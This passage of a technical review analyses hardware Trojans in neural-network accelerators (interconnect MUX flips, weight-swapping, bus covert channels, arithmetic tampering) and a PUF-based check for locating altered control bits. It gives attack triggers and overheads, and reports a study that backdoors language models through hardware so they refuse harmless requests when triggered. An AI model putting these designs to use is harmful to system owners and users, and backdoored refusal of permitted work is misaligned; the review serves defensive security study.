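
$$86.20 = (1-p)\times 98.21 + p\times 8.93$$

which gives p ≈ 13%. The same calculation gives about 18% for AlexNet and 14% for VGG. Far fewer ordinary images than that contain the 20-bit pattern: 0.45% in MNIST and 5.42% in CIFAR-10, by Hou and colleagues' own count.

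Two explanations for the 86.20% seem possible. The researchers altered some images on purpose to set off the Trojan, and these may have made up the rest, which would mean a severe attack on roughly one image in seven. Or the Trojan fired on many more images, perhaps all of them, but did less harm to each. That could happen if the trigger is active only while the matching bits pass through the accelerator, so that most of the convolution finishes correctly. The researchers don't mention a circuit that would keep the Trojan active after the match.

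### How often ordinary images set it off

The image trigger stays secret only if ordinary images rarely match it. Hou and colleagues tested this on 50,000 images with patterns of different lengths. The first two columns of percentages below are their measurements. The other two are the rates expected from random bits if the trigger checked one fixed position, or every possible position, in a CIFAR-10-sized image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 24,576 bits).

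| Length of pattern | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Random bits, one place | Random bits, every place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 99.98% | 86.23% | 0.39% | Nearly 100% |
| 12 bits | 94.99% | 30.49% | 0.024% | 99.8% |
| 16 bits | 37.53% | 4.15% | 0.0015% | 31% |
| 20 bits | 5.42% | 0.45% | 0.0001% | 2.3% |
| 24 bits | Almost none | Almost none | 0.000006% | 0.15% |

If the trigger compared eight bits at one fixed place, random data would match it in about one of every 256 images, but the measured rate on CIFAR-10 is 99.98%. Real pixels aren't random, and an attacker could choose a common value. In MNIST, most of the background is black, so a pattern of zeros near the corner would match almost every digit. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such shared background, so it is hard to see how one fixed place could match in nearly all of them.

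Hou and colleagues do not say which part of the image the trigger checks. Their numbers are much closer to the last column, which suggests that it compares the pattern with the data at many positions, perhaps as the pixels stream past. The group also applied for a patent on the attack, and Patsnap's *Hardware Trojan attack method for on-chip interconnection structure of reconfigurable accelerator* (2021) describes the trigger as a circuit that compares the configuration information or 20 bits of image data with a preset condition. That description would fit a check at one position or at many.

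A Trojan that checks every position has thousands of chances to fire on each image, so it needs a much longer trigger pattern to stay hidden. With a 20-bit pattern, about one CIFAR-10 image in 18 sets it off, so a test with 100 images would almost certainly trigger it. The overall accuracy score might not reveal this, because AlexNet gets about 13% of the images wrong anyway. Comparing each answer with that of the same network running in software would be more likely to reveal it.

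A 24-bit pattern avoids most of this. Hou and colleagues give 24 bits both when describing the experiment and when discussing the trigger's size, but their accuracy results are for 20 bits. The 20-bit pattern is more conspicuous than the 24-bit one they recommend for stealth.

The attacker can also trigger the Trojan by putting the pattern into an image. Hou and colleagues did this with a 6 and an 8 from MNIST and with a car and a dog from CIFAR-10, changing 20 bits in each. The altered images look almost identical to the originals. If those bits are adjacent, they span only three or four of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. The match has to be exact, though. Resizing, compression or camera noise would probably destroy the pattern before it reached the accelerator, so the attacker needs to control the digital file or the last step before inference.

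### What the Trojan costs

The infected accelerator uses 84,578 LUTs, 228 (0.27%) more than the clean one's 84,350. Hou and colleagues say the added logic lies outside the critical paths, the slowest routes through the circuit, which limit its clock speed. They do not report power consumption.

The Trojan's 228 LUTs are a small addition to the accelerator, but far more than the circuit Hou and colleagues describe would need. Checking 24 bits against a fixed pattern takes about five six-input LUTs, four to check six bits each and a fifth to combine the results. The XOR gate needs at most one more. The tested Trojan may therefore have flipped control bits in many places, which would help to explain why accuracy fell to chance in a grid of 484 PEs. Hou and colleagues do not say how many bits it flipped, or which ones.

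Part of the difference may also come from the design software, which can rearrange the whole circuit after a small change. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example from an accelerator for a spiking network, whose units exchange short pulses instead of ordinary numbers. Adding a Trojan raised the number of LUTs from 44,704 to 44,766 but lowered the number of flip-flops by eight, even though an added circuit would not be expected to remove any.

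That Trojan changes the interconnect with only 62 LUTs, and it makes the network choose the same one of four card suits every time. Several other attacks ruin a network's accuracy with similarly little hardware. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes Trojans that reduce LeNet-5's accuracy to 15.2% by tampering with its weights, using at most 136 extra LUTs. Ahmed and colleagues' most damaging Trojan on MNIST needed more, 896 LUTs, which added 6.5% to a much smaller accelerator.

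### From RNA to other accelerators

Hou and colleagues expect the attack to work on most accelerators for convolutional networks, since these also use MUXs to connect their PEs. This is plausible for the basic mechanism, because an XOR gate can invert a control bit in any design that has one. The loss of accuracy may differ between designs, because it depends on what the bit controls and how many sums pass through it. Hou and colleagues tested only RNA, with three networks that were old by 2024 and two datasets of small images. They planned to repeat the work on open-source accelerators.

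The experiment also doesn't show how hard the attack would be for an outsider. According to Patsnap, the group inserted the Trojan by editing the accelerator's source code in Verilog, a hardware description language. They had designed RNA and knew what each control bit did. Someone with only the bitstream would first have to find the right MUXs among more than 84,000 LUTs.

The closest thing to a replication is the same group's August 2024 follow-up, *A Novel Two-Level Protection Scheme against Hardware Trojans*. It simulates the accelerator's behaviour under 1,000 attacks, with the Trojan in 1% to 5% of RNA's interconnects and an AlexNet that distinguishes cats from dogs. The simulation measured how often a protection scheme repaired the damage, so it doesn't provide a second estimate of how much accuracy the Trojan destroys. The article also lists RNA's largest kernel as 6×6 instead of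 11×11, without explaining the difference.

*Hu-Fu* (2018) used MUXs to drop terms from a sum before Yang, Hou and colleagues did. Its Trojan sits in the adder stage of a PE and replaces the products of selected weights with zero. The attacker trains the network beforehand so that the remaining weights form a second, malicious network, which gives the attacker some control over the wrong answers. Hou and colleagues' Trojan drops whole kernel rows from a network that was not trained for the attack, so the attacker needs no access to the training but has little control over the result.

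A Trojan's location may matter as much as what it does. *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators* (Sun, Halak and Kazmierski, 2025) reports a large-scale study of Trojans in accelerators, mainly ones that compute approximately to save resources. It identifies a specific set of PEs as "important" and bases its countermeasures on such findings. If RNA has similar weak points, one flipped bit could be serious in one place and barely noticeable in another. Hou and colleagues list the wrong sum for each MUX but not the accuracy, so their results can't show whether this happens.

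An attacker can even rewire an accelerator without changing its answers at first. Heidary and Joardar, in *Aging Attack on Systolic Array-based AI accelerators via NBTI-Induced Aging*, swap the input wires of selected adders in a systolic array. Every sum is still correct because a + b equals b + a, but certain transistors spend more time under the voltage that wears them out, so the circuit slows down sooner than normal. The attack needs no trigger, and a new chip with the swapped wires would pass a functional test.

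## How do Trojans in buses, memory and arithmetic units compare?

Most published accelerator Trojans swap weights on the way into the chip, copy data from the bus or alter the numbers that the PEs compute, without changing the interconnect. Like Hou and colleagues' Trojan, they may make the network give wrong answers, but every MUX between the PEs still has the right setting, so a check that only reads the interconnect's control bits would miss them.

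The review *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (2025) groups attacks by whether the attacker can reach memory and buses outside the chip, structures on the chip, or the design and manufacturing process. Hardware Trojans all fall into the last group, so grouping them by the part of the accelerator they tamper with is more useful for working out which checks could find them.

### Weights on their way into the chip

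In *Evil from Within* (2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues attacked the commercial accelerator that comes with Vitis AI, AMD's software for running neural networks on its FPGAs. The accelerator's on-chip memory is too small to hold a whole network, so the weights are loaded layer by layer. For each layer, the processor sends load instructions with the weights' address in shared memory, and a circuit named the LOAD engine copies the weights onto the chip in lines of 16 bytes.

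The Trojan sits in the LOAD engine and holds a short list of addresses and replacement lines. When a load instruction contains an address on the list, a shift register marks which lines to replace, and a MUX passes the replacements to on-chip memory instead of the originals. The accelerator's arithmetic still works correctly, but it uses the attacker's weights.

The altered weights exist only inside the accelerator. The model file and shared memory still hold the original weights, so the file's cryptographic hash is correct, and a program that scans the stored model for backdoors finds none.

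The researchers wanted a traffic-sign network to read a stop sign as "right of way" whenever the image contained a small square pattern. The Trojan has to store every replacement, so they looked for a backdoor that changes very few weights. They retrained only the last layer and penalised changes to it. Penalising the number of changes seemed to work best at first, since two altered weights were enough. But those two changes were large, and the accelerator stores weights as 8-bit whole numbers. The conversion to these numbers, quantisation, divides the range from the smallest weight α to the largest weight β into equal steps of size

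$$s=\frac{\beta-\alpha}{2^8-1}$$

If the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1, each step is about 0.0008. Raising a single weight to 0.3 doubles the step to about 0.0016, so nearly all the other stored numbers change too. In the experiment, changing two weights altered 43,739 stored numbers. Penalising the total size of the changes instead led to only seven altered weights.

Seven replaced weights were too few on the FPGA. With 30, the attack succeeded 78.15% of the time, and replacing more raised this only to about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed around 94%, close to the clean network's 94.49% after quantisation. The 30 weights are 0.069% of the roughly 44,000 in the last layer. Warnecke and colleagues give this as a percentage of the whole model's parameters, but the model, a version of VGG-16, has many millions. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuitry 0.24% larger and added no clock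 cycles.

An ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal this. Warnecke and colleagues suggest comparing many of the accelerator's outputs with those of the same quantised network run in software, though this would not identify the pattern that triggers the backdoor. Comparing exact scores as well as the winning classes would probably help. The Trojan swaps the weights for every image, so even images without the pattern should show small differences in their scores.

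The attacker needs access twice, first to put the Trojan into the accelerator and later to copy the network and work out the replacement weights. In the full attack, a hidden programming interface would deliver these weights to the Trojan. The researchers didn't build that interface and loaded the weights with a new bitstream instead, so delivery through the interface remains untested. The owner could stop the Trojan from finding its targets by shuffling the order in which the weights arrive, but this wouldn't reveal the Trojan.

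Other Trojans tamper with weights less selectively. The six in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* lower accuracy gradually over time. The attacker first has to find out which weights matter most, and IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses* describes how to rank them by partial derivatives. If L is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, then a small change Δw in a weight w changes it by about

$$\Delta L\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w$$

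Changing a weight by 0.1 adds about 0.5 to the loss if the weight's derivative is 5, but only about 0.001 if the derivative is 0.01. An attacker would therefore waste circuitry by targeting the second weight.

Hou and colleagues also describe Int-Monitor, an earlier Trojan that attacks the buffer holding a network's biases. It monitors the interrupt signals between the processor and the accelerator and prevents neurons from activating. It added an average of 0.5% more hardware to one accelerator and 0.2% to another. However, Int-Monitor leaves the accelerator unresponsive, which a user would notice much sooner than a misclassified stop sign.

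### Hidden messages and leaks on the bus

A Trojan on the bus doesn't have to change any data. *Hiding Hardware Trojan Communication Channels in Partially Specified SoC Bus Functionality* (Fern, San and colleagues, 2016) uses idle moments on the bus. In the AXI4 standard, each data channel has a VALID signal. When VALID is 0, the standard doesn't specify what the data lines should contain, and the tools that check a bus for errors ignore them.

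In these gaps, a Trojan in one component can put stolen data on the lines. The Trojan also sets some otherwise unused control signals to an agreed pattern, so that a second Trojan elsewhere on the chip can recognise the message. If the receiver is busy with normal traffic, a small queue holds the data until the next gap. The Trojans never change, block or add a valid transfer.

Fern and colleagues built such a channel on AXI4-Lite, a simpler version of the bus, and it passed compliance checks from ARM, the company behind the standard. They also put one into a complete system running Linux, where an unprivileged program used it to obtain data belonging to the administrator account. That system was a general-purpose chip design, not a neural-network accelerator. The same gaps would exist on an AXI bus that carries weights and images, though an attacker would still need a Trojan at both ends.

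This channel also lacks the rare trigger that many detection methods look for. Idle cycles are common, so the added logic may be active much of the time. The altered circuit's power use and delays differ from those of a clean one, but measuring the difference usually requires a golden reference, a version known to be clean. Fern and colleagues assume that the Trojan was already in the source code, so such a version may not exist.

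Some buses use MUXs to connect components, and a hidden channel through such a bus needs extra logic inside it. The accelerator's configuration word doesn't control these bus MUXs, which are different from the ones that join PEs, so checking the word wouldn't reveal the channel.

*DNN model theft through trojan side-channel on edge FPGA accelerator* (Chandrasekar, Lam and Thambipillai, 2024) demonstrates a bus Trojan that steals the design of a neural network from the Versatile Tensor Accelerator (VTA), a widely used FPGA design. The Trojan monitors the AXI signals of VTA's submodules to track their memory transfers, then sends the recorded data out through a UART, a simple serial port.

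Memory traffic gives clues about the network because each layer reads and writes characteristic amounts of data. A layer with a 3×3 kernel, 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 3 × 3 × 64 × 128 = 73,728 weights, which take up 73,728 bytes at 8 bits each. A layer with a 1×1 kernel, 576 input channels and 128 output channels has the same number of weights but reads a different amount of input data for an image of the same size, so an attacker who can see both the weight and input transfers can tell the two layers apart.

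The Trojan only leaks information. VTA still computes the right answer for every image, so neither an accuracy test nor a comparison with software would reveal it. Someone monitoring the serial port might notice the unexpected traffic if the port is normally quiet.

### Multipliers, adders and activation functions

The first proposals for neural-network Trojans targeted the arithmetic. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) considers an attacker who wants the network to misclassify one chosen input image. The attacker runs the image through the network, records the values entering one layer, and calculates which of that layer's outputs to change. The Trojan's trigger recognises the recorded values. Its payload can be a MUX that replaces a neuron's output, a multiplier that gives a wrong result for those inputs, or an altered activation function.

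In Clements and Lao's simulations, changing 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer of a digit-recognition network, or about two of 5,880, was enough to cause a wrong answer. Forcing a class of the attacker's choice took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. The paper's abstract gives the 0.03% figure for forcing a chosen class, but the detailed results give it for causing any wrong answer. Clements and Lao didn't build the Trojan circuit, so the share of neurons is only a rough guide to its size.

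Later work targeted actual accelerator blocks. Hou and colleagues mention one Trojan in the multipliers and adder tree of an FPGA accelerator and another in a block that computes ReLU. Both could steer the network's outputs.

*Hu-Fu*, which drops products from the sum inside a PE, is the closest of these early attacks to an interconnect Trojan. If a PE adds its products one after another, the attacker may not need extra MUXs and can instead reuse the PE's existing reset signal by adding a trigger wire and an OR gate. The researchers estimated that this would add almost no hardware on an FPGA, because the OR gate fits into a logic block that the PE already uses.

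In one test on CIFAR-10, the malicious network hidden in the remaining weights swapped aeroplanes and cars with a success rate of 92.6%. While the Trojan was dormant, accuracy was 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for a network without the attack. The Trojan has its own trigger wire, so it doesn't change the control bits that regroup the PEs.

### Triggers inside the network

A trigger can also respond to the values passing between layers. *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021) considers a network split across several FPGAs, with an attacker who builds only some of the middle layers. The attacker never sees the input image or the network's final output, but receives sample inputs and outputs for testing those layers, which the attacker can use to estimate how a layer's outputs (its feature maps) are distributed.

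Odetola and colleagues treat the distribution as roughly normal and choose trigger values more than three standard deviations from the mean. Only about 0.27% of values in a normal distribution lie that far out, but a layer with 1,000 outputs would still produce two or three of them per image. A stealthy trigger therefore has to respond to a narrower range. On a small PYNQ board, the attack used up to 2% more LUTs and less than 1% more resources overall. The Trojan activates at unpredictable times, which makes it hard to reproduce in a test but also prevents the attacker from choosing when it activates.

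The attack in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* gives the attacker that control. Its trigger checks the output of one neuron for a chosen sequence of pulses, or spikes. The attacker computes an input that makes the neuron produce that sequence. Finding such an input took about two minutes in a simulated gesture-recognition network. None of the 1,341 ordinary recordings in the dataset produced the sequence.

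The payload makes the neuron fire continuously. The accelerator sends each spike as a message containing the neuron's address, and the Trojan inserts three MUXs where these messages leave a group of neurons. Once active, it adds a false spike at every time step. On an FPGA that recognised the four suits of playing cards, accuracy fell from 85% to 25%, the same as guessing, while power use rose by only one milliwatt.

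The loss of accuracy depended heavily on which neuron was affected. In a simulated digit-recognition network, continuous firing of the most damaging single neuron in the second layer lowered accuracy by 0.61%, compared with 89.29% for the most damaging one in the fourth layer.

*HAMLOCK* divides the attack between the network and the hardware. The attacker edits the weights so that up to three neurons give unusually large outputs when an image contains a certain pattern. On clean hardware, this does not change the answer. On the infected accelerator, a small circuit checks a few bits of those outputs and, if they are large enough, raises the score of the attacker's chosen class. The attack worked every time on three image datasets, with an overhead as low as 0.01%. The researchers describe the Trojan as undetectable, but they base this on its small size and did not run any hardware detection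 tests.

### Transformers and generated accelerators

In November 2026, some of the same researchers extended the idea to language models in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026). Altering one score can make a classifier give a wrong answer, but a language model has to write whole sentences. The researchers therefore stored the unwanted behaviour in the model's edited weights and used the hardware to switch it on. The Trojan reads some activations inside the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. If these activations match the trigger, the Trojan overwrites a few values in a later layer, which switches on the behaviour stored in the weights.

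The models refused harmless requests in nearly all the tests that triggered the Trojan, but otherwise behaved almost normally. The trigger can be a word the model writes itself, so inspecting the user's prompt would not always reveal it.

The hardware results need more caution. Amgain and colleagues added the Trojan to an open-source FPGA design for a tiny language model, and the circuit grew by only a handful of LUTs and flip-flops. But they measured the attack's success on models with billions of parameters, which are far too big for that design. The reported increase is also smaller than expected for a circuit that compares several pairs of 32-bit numbers. This may be partly because the design software rearranged other logic, since the researchers note that the totals can vary between runs.

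Other attacks target tools that generate accelerators automatically. Ahmed and colleagues, whose own Trojan changes the final scores in FINN, cite a 2025 attack by Bhuekar on Gemmini, which generates accelerators based on systolic arrays. Hidden instructions make the hardware alter individual bits of the network's parameters, so this attack belongs with the weight Trojans. Ahmed and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Dharavath and others of Trojans in transformer, convolutional and systolic accelerators. They briefly report that these Trojans severely reduced accuracy with little overhead, but don't say whether any of them changed the connections between PEs.

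### What a check on the control bits could notice

Among the Trojans that are clearly described, only the one by Hou and colleagues changes an interconnect control bit. *Hu-Fu* and the spiking-network Trojan can add MUXs, but these have their own control signals. Heidary and Joardar's ageing attack swaps wires inside the adders and leaves every setting unchanged. A check for any of these three would have to detect the added circuitry or the swapped wires.

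In the interconnect Trojan, the XOR gate inverts the configuration bit on its way to the MUX, so the stored configuration word can remain correct, like the stored model in Warnecke and colleagues' attack. The check would therefore have to read the signal that reaches the MUX while the Trojan is active.

A Trojan's size is a poor indicator of whether it is in a bus, memory or arithmetic unit. The published percentages are also hard to compare because they refer to accelerators of very different sizes. For example, the LUTs that enlarged Ahmed and colleagues' MNIST design by 6.71% would have added only about 1.1% to Hou and colleagues' accelerator.

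| Trojan | Location | Trigger | Effect | Overhead | Interconnect control bit changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | MUXs between PEs | Kernel size or bits in the image data | Adds up the wrong products | 228 LUTs (0.27%) | Yes, while active |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Weight loading | Address of the target weights; the backdoor also needs a pattern in the image | Stop sign read as "right of way" | 0.24% more circuitry | No |
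| *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* | Weights | Damage builds up over time | Accuracy as low as 15.2% | Up to 136 LUTs (about 0.30%) | No |
| Fern and colleagues | General chip bus | Idle bus cycles | Passes data secretly | Small part of the chip | No |
| Chandrasekar and colleagues | AXI signals in VTA | Memory transfers | Leaks the network's architecture | — | No |
| Clements and Lao | Multipliers or activation functions | Values produced by one chosen image | Misclassifies that image | Simulation only | No |
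| *Hu-Fu* | Adders inside PEs | Separate trigger wire | Switches to a hidden second network | Almost none (estimate) | No |
| Heidary and Joardar | Adder inputs | None | Circuit ages faster | Swapped wires | No |
| Odetola and colleagues | Middle layers | Rare feature-map values | Misclassification | Up to 2% more LUTs | No |
| *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* | Output path of one neuron | Chosen spike sequence | Always gives the same answer | 62 LUTs (0.14%) | No, but adds three MUXs |
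| *HAMLOCK* | Activations and final scores | Large outputs from up to three neurons | Forces a chosen class | As low as 0.01% | No |
| Amgain and colleagues | Transformer activations | Pattern across several activations | Switches on behaviour hidden in the model | A few LUTs and flip-flops | No |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Final scores | Number of inferences | Raises, lowers or swaps scores | Up to 6.71% more LUTs | No |

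## How does a PUF check find and locate a changed connection?

The check that Hou and colleagues proposed in January 2024 copies control bits from the interconnect into an arbiter PUF as its challenge. If a Trojan flips one of these bits, the PUF receives a different challenge, and some of its responses no longer match those recorded at enrolment. A tester can then switch off parts of the PUF to narrow down which bit changed.

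### The race inside an arbiter PUF

Lim (2004) proposed the arbiter PUF in *Extracting Secret Keys from Integrated Circuits* and tested it on custom chips. The circuit sends a signal into two paths at the same moment. Both paths run through a row of stages, each with a switch controlled by one challenge bit. The two signals go straight on if the bit is 0 and swap paths if it is 1. At the end of the row, an arbiter outputs a single bit. In Hou and colleagues' circuit, this bit is 1 if the signal on the bottom path arrives first and 0 otherwise.

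The paths have the same design, so a warmer chip or a lower supply voltage slows both by similar amounts. This makes the order of arrival more stable than either path's delay.

Imam and colleagues describe the race with a simple rule. Let Δᵢ be how far the top signal is behind the bottom one after stage i, starting from Δ₀ = 0. Each stage adds a small difference of its own, αᵢ if the signals go straight and βᵢ if they cross:

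$$\Delta_i=\begin{cases}\Delta_{i-1}+\alpha_i & \text{if } c_i=0\\ -\Delta_{i-1}+\beta_i & \text{if } c_i=1\end{cases}$$

The minus sign is there because the signals have changed places, so a lead for the top path becomes a lead for the bottom one. Take a PUF with four stages and these invented differences, in picoseconds:

| Stage | Straight (α) | Crossed (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
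| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |

For the challenge 0000, the gap is 3 picoseconds after the first stage, then 2, 4 and 2. The top signal arrives 2 picoseconds late, so the response is 1. Flipping the third bit changes the gaps to 3, 2, −1 and −3, and the response becomes 0. Flipping the second bit instead changes them to 3, 1, 3 and 1, but the response is still 1. Changing the challenge always changes the race but not always the response, so a tester has to compare many responses.

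The circuit in *Spatially Placed Arbiter PUFs on an FPGA for UAV Swarm Sensing Nodes* (Blionas and Andreatos, 2026) is small, with two LUTs for each stage and two more for the arbiter. Its controller applies the challenge, waits a microsecond for the switches to settle and launches the signal. The race ends within nanoseconds, but the controller waits a millisecond before reading the result, to be safe.

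### How many responses one flipped bit changes

Flipping a bit reverses the lead that one signal had built up over the other before that stage. The response changes only if this lead is larger than everything the later stages contribute. The chance that a flip changes the response therefore rises along the row, from low near the start to nearly certain near the end.

Imam and colleagues' rule makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect, although neither they nor Hou and colleagues do so. Suppose there are 64 stages, all with equally large random differences, and that the tester uses random challenges. The average share of responses that change when bit i flips is then about

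$$P_i\approx\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{i-\tfrac12}{64}}$$

This gives 6% for the first stage, 15% for the fourth, about half for the 32nd and 94% for the last.

The effects of two flipped bits can partly cancel. The first flip reverses the signals' order and the second restores it, so only the stages in between have a different effect on the result. If the two bits are in neighbouring stages, about 8% of the responses change, even in the middle of the row, where a single flip would change half.

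The check works only if neither path is inherently much faster than the other, which is hard to achieve on an FPGA. In the four-stage example, the final gap lies between −7 and +7 picoseconds for all 16 challenges. If the wire from the top path to the arbiter were 10 picoseconds slower than the wire from the bottom path, every response would be 1 and the check would find no flipped bits.

Imam and colleagues saw this when they built a common FPGA variant in which the signals never swap paths. It returned 0 for every challenge, even after they tried to balance the paths in software. Other researchers have got such designs to work by carefully routing them by hand. A version with crossing paths gave a good mix of 0s and 1s, but its responses were nearly the same on every board because routing differences outweighed manufacturing differences.

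To detect a changed control bit, a PUF's response has to depend on the challenge, but it doesn't have to differ from one chip to the next. Boards that give nearly identical responses are therefore less of a problem than they would be for authentication, and the PUF's placement matters more. Blionas and Andreatos built the same PUF at 20 places on an FPGA, and any two versions differed in 47.7% of their response bits on average. When they loaded the same version onto a second board, only 2.1% of the bits differed. A tester therefore has to keep the PUF's placement and routing exactly as they were at enrolment, or about half the response bits could change without any tampering.

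### Control bits as the challenge

Hou and colleagues' PUF has 64 stages, so it needs 64 challenge bits. A matrix of 64 MUXs takes these bits from the configuration words of the accelerator's 22 lines of PEs. Each MUX picks one bit out of the nine or ten in a word.

If every line has one such word, the interconnect has between 198 and 220 control bits, and a single challenge contains less than a third of them. Flipping a bit that no MUX has selected doesn't change the challenge, so checking the whole interconnect would take at least four different settings of the matrix.

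The MUX settings also determine how many challenges are available. RNA has three kernel sizes, so with fixed settings the tester would get only three challenges. But each of the three configuration words contains both 0s and 1s, so a MUX can supply either value by selecting a different bit. By changing the settings, the tester could produce a very large number of challenges while the accelerator stays in one mode. Hou and colleagues don't say how they varied the settings.

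Another open question is where the matrix reads the bits. The wires to the PUF must branch off after the Trojan's XOR gate, because the stored configuration word can stay correct during an attack.

An earlier system also used configuration data as a PUF challenge, but hashed it first. *An Autonomous, Self-Authenticating, and Self-Contained Secure Boot Process* (2018) describes BulletProoF, a circuit that starts up before the rest of the design. It reads its own configuration back from the FPGA and uses a cryptographic hash of it as the challenge for a PUF that measures path delays. The responses form the key that decrypts the rest of the design. If someone has tampered with BulletProoF's bitstream, the key is wrong and the system doesn't start.

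Hashing makes a small change much easier to detect, because one altered bit changes many bits of the challenge, but it also removes any information about where the change was. Hou and colleagues feed in the raw bits, so a single flip may affect only a few per cent of the responses, but each stage of the PUF still corresponds to a particular control bit.

### Skipping sets to find the changed bit

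Hou and colleagues use this correspondence by dividing the 64 stages into 16 sets of four. After each set, a pair of MUXs selects either the signals that went through the set or those that bypassed it. The control signal for set i is choose[i], and a value of 1 selects the bypass.

Suppose a Trojan has flipped C[3], one of the four challenge bits in set 1. Some responses differ from the enrolled ones when the signals go through set 1, but the responses match when the signals bypass it, because C[3] then doesn't affect the race. The tester would need enrolled responses for each bypass setting, because skipping a set removes four stages from the race and so changes the responses even on a clean device.

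If both set 1 and set 2 contain changed bits, skipping one set isn't enough, because the other still affects the race. The third column below shows the results Hou and colleagues list for this case. The other two columns follow from the same logic.

| Set 1 | Set 2 | Both sets affected | Only set 1 affected | Only set 2 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped | Skipped | Match | Match | Match |
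| Skipped | Active | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |
| Active | Skipped | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| Active | Active | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |

A match in the top row shows only that no other set is affected. The tester needs the two middle rows to tell whether the fault is in set 1, set 2 or both.

The tester should also look for a full match rather than a drop in mismatches. Two flipped bits can partly cancel, so skipping one of two affected sets may increase the number of mismatches.

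A full match still leaves four possible bits for each affected set. To narrow these down, the tester could switch one of the four MUXs to a different control bit and repeat the comparison, provided the new selection also has enrolled responses.

### The test with one Trojan

Hou and colleagues put a Trojan in set 1, skipped each of the 16 sets in turn and compared the responses with the originals:

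| Responses that matched | Sets that gave this result when skipped |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 98% | 3, 6 and 9 |
| 97% | 2, 8 and 12 |
| 96% | 10 and 14 |
| 95% | 4, 5, 11 and 13 |
| 93% | 15 |
| 91% | 7 and 16 |

Only skipping set 1 gives a full match, which correctly places the Trojan in set 1. The paper's explanation of the other results is confusing because it suggests that a mismatch points to a Trojan in the skipped set, when it actually means that the Trojan is in one of the sets still active. Otherwise, the results would indicate Trojans in 15 clean sets.

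The differences are small, averaging 4.5% over the 15 runs with mismatches. If set 1 is at the start of the row, this roughly matches the estimate above for a flip in the first stage. In that case Hou and colleagues happened to test the location where a Trojan is hardest to detect, and one in set 16 should change more than 80% of the responses. But the differences may instead be small because the flipped bit was part of only some of the challenges, if the tester kept changing the selections. Noise can also produce mismatches of a few per cent, and the article doesn't give the details needed to tell whether it did here.

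Hou and colleagues do not report how many responses they compared, whether they repeated the measurements, or the temperature and supply voltage. Their match rates include six different whole percentages between 91% and 98%, which would require comparing at least 80 responses; 100 would be a natural choice.

The article doesn't report a run with a clean accelerator and all 16 sets active, which would have shown how often responses change without a Trojan. The full match with set 1 skipped partly makes up for the missing run, because it shows that 60 of the stages gave stable responses in at least one run. It also suggests that the PUF had the same placement and routing with and without the Trojan.

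By comparison, Blionas and Andreatos measured all 256 possible challenges of their smaller PUF 20 times each. They report that the room was at 28 °C, that nothing else was running on the FPGA, and that 99.88% of the bits agreed with the majority result. They also published the raw data. Those conditions were easier than the ones in a working accelerator, but another team could repeat the measurement.

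### The test with two Trojans

In another experiment, Hou and colleagues used two Trojans and skipped two sets at a time. They got a full match only when they skipped sets 4 and 11. If only one of these had contained a Trojan, every pair that included it would have matched, so the result suggests that both did.

The description of the settings contradicts the rest of the article, probably because it swaps 0 and 1. It says that two of the choose signals were 0 and the others were 1, which by the article's own definition would bypass 14 sets and leave two active. With two affected sets out of 16, any of the 91 pairs of clean sets would then match. A single matching pair makes sense only if the researchers bypassed two sets and left 14 active.

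The number of pairs is also puzzling. Hou and colleagues say that they could skip any two sets, which gave 64 combinations. Sixteen sets actually form

$$\frac{16\times15}{2}=120$$

pairs, so 56 are missing, and the article doesn't explain how the researchers chose the rest. This doesn't undermine the result for sets 4 and 11, because that match already rules out changed bits elsewhere. It would matter to a tester who didn't know where the Trojans were. A search through only 64 of the 120 pairs would have little more than an even chance of including the right one.

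The researchers knew where the Trojans were in both experiments. The results matched those positions, but this is weaker evidence than finding Trojans that someone else had hidden.

### What the check costs

The PUF adds 484 LUTs to the accelerator's 84,350, an increase of 0.57%. This is about twice the 228 LUTs that the Trojan adds.

If each stage takes two LUTs, as in Blionas and Andreatos's design, the switches account for 128 of the 484 LUTs. The bypass MUXs would take another 32, so the ability to locate a Trojan requires very few extra LUTs. The remaining 324 may include buffers in the delay paths and the matrix that selects the control bits. Hou and colleagues list only the delay path, the enable logic and the arbiter as the PUF's main parts, so it isn't clear whether they counted the matrix. They also don't mention the circuit or software that would store the enrolled responses and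 make the comparison.

### Searching for an unknown number of Trojans

A real tester wouldn't know how many sets are affected. Hou and colleagues don't discuss how long a search would take in that case, but the number of possible groups gives an answer. The tester could skip one set at a time, then every pair, then every group of three, until the responses match. The number of runs grows quickly:

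| Affected sets | Runs needed at worst | Challenge bits still active in the last runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 60 |
| 2 | 136 | 56 |
| 3 | 696 | 52 |
| 4 | 2,516 | 48 |

Even the last of these is manageable, since 2,516 runs take about four minutes at 100 responses per run and a millisecond per response. The greater difficulty is that the Trojan has to stay active throughout, and the owner needs a stable enrolled record for each of the 2,516 settings.

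The alternative is to activate one set at a time and bypass the other 15. A mismatch then means that the active set contains a changed bit. This takes 16 runs no matter how many sets are affected, and the owner needs only 16 records.

The check can miss a flipped bit because each run has only four challenge bits, and therefore 16 possible challenges. A flipped bit swaps these challenges in pairs. For example, if the last bit flips, the PUF receives 0001 when it should receive 0000, and vice versa. If the PUF happens to give the same response to both challenges in all eight pairs, the check can't detect the flip, even with repeated measurements.

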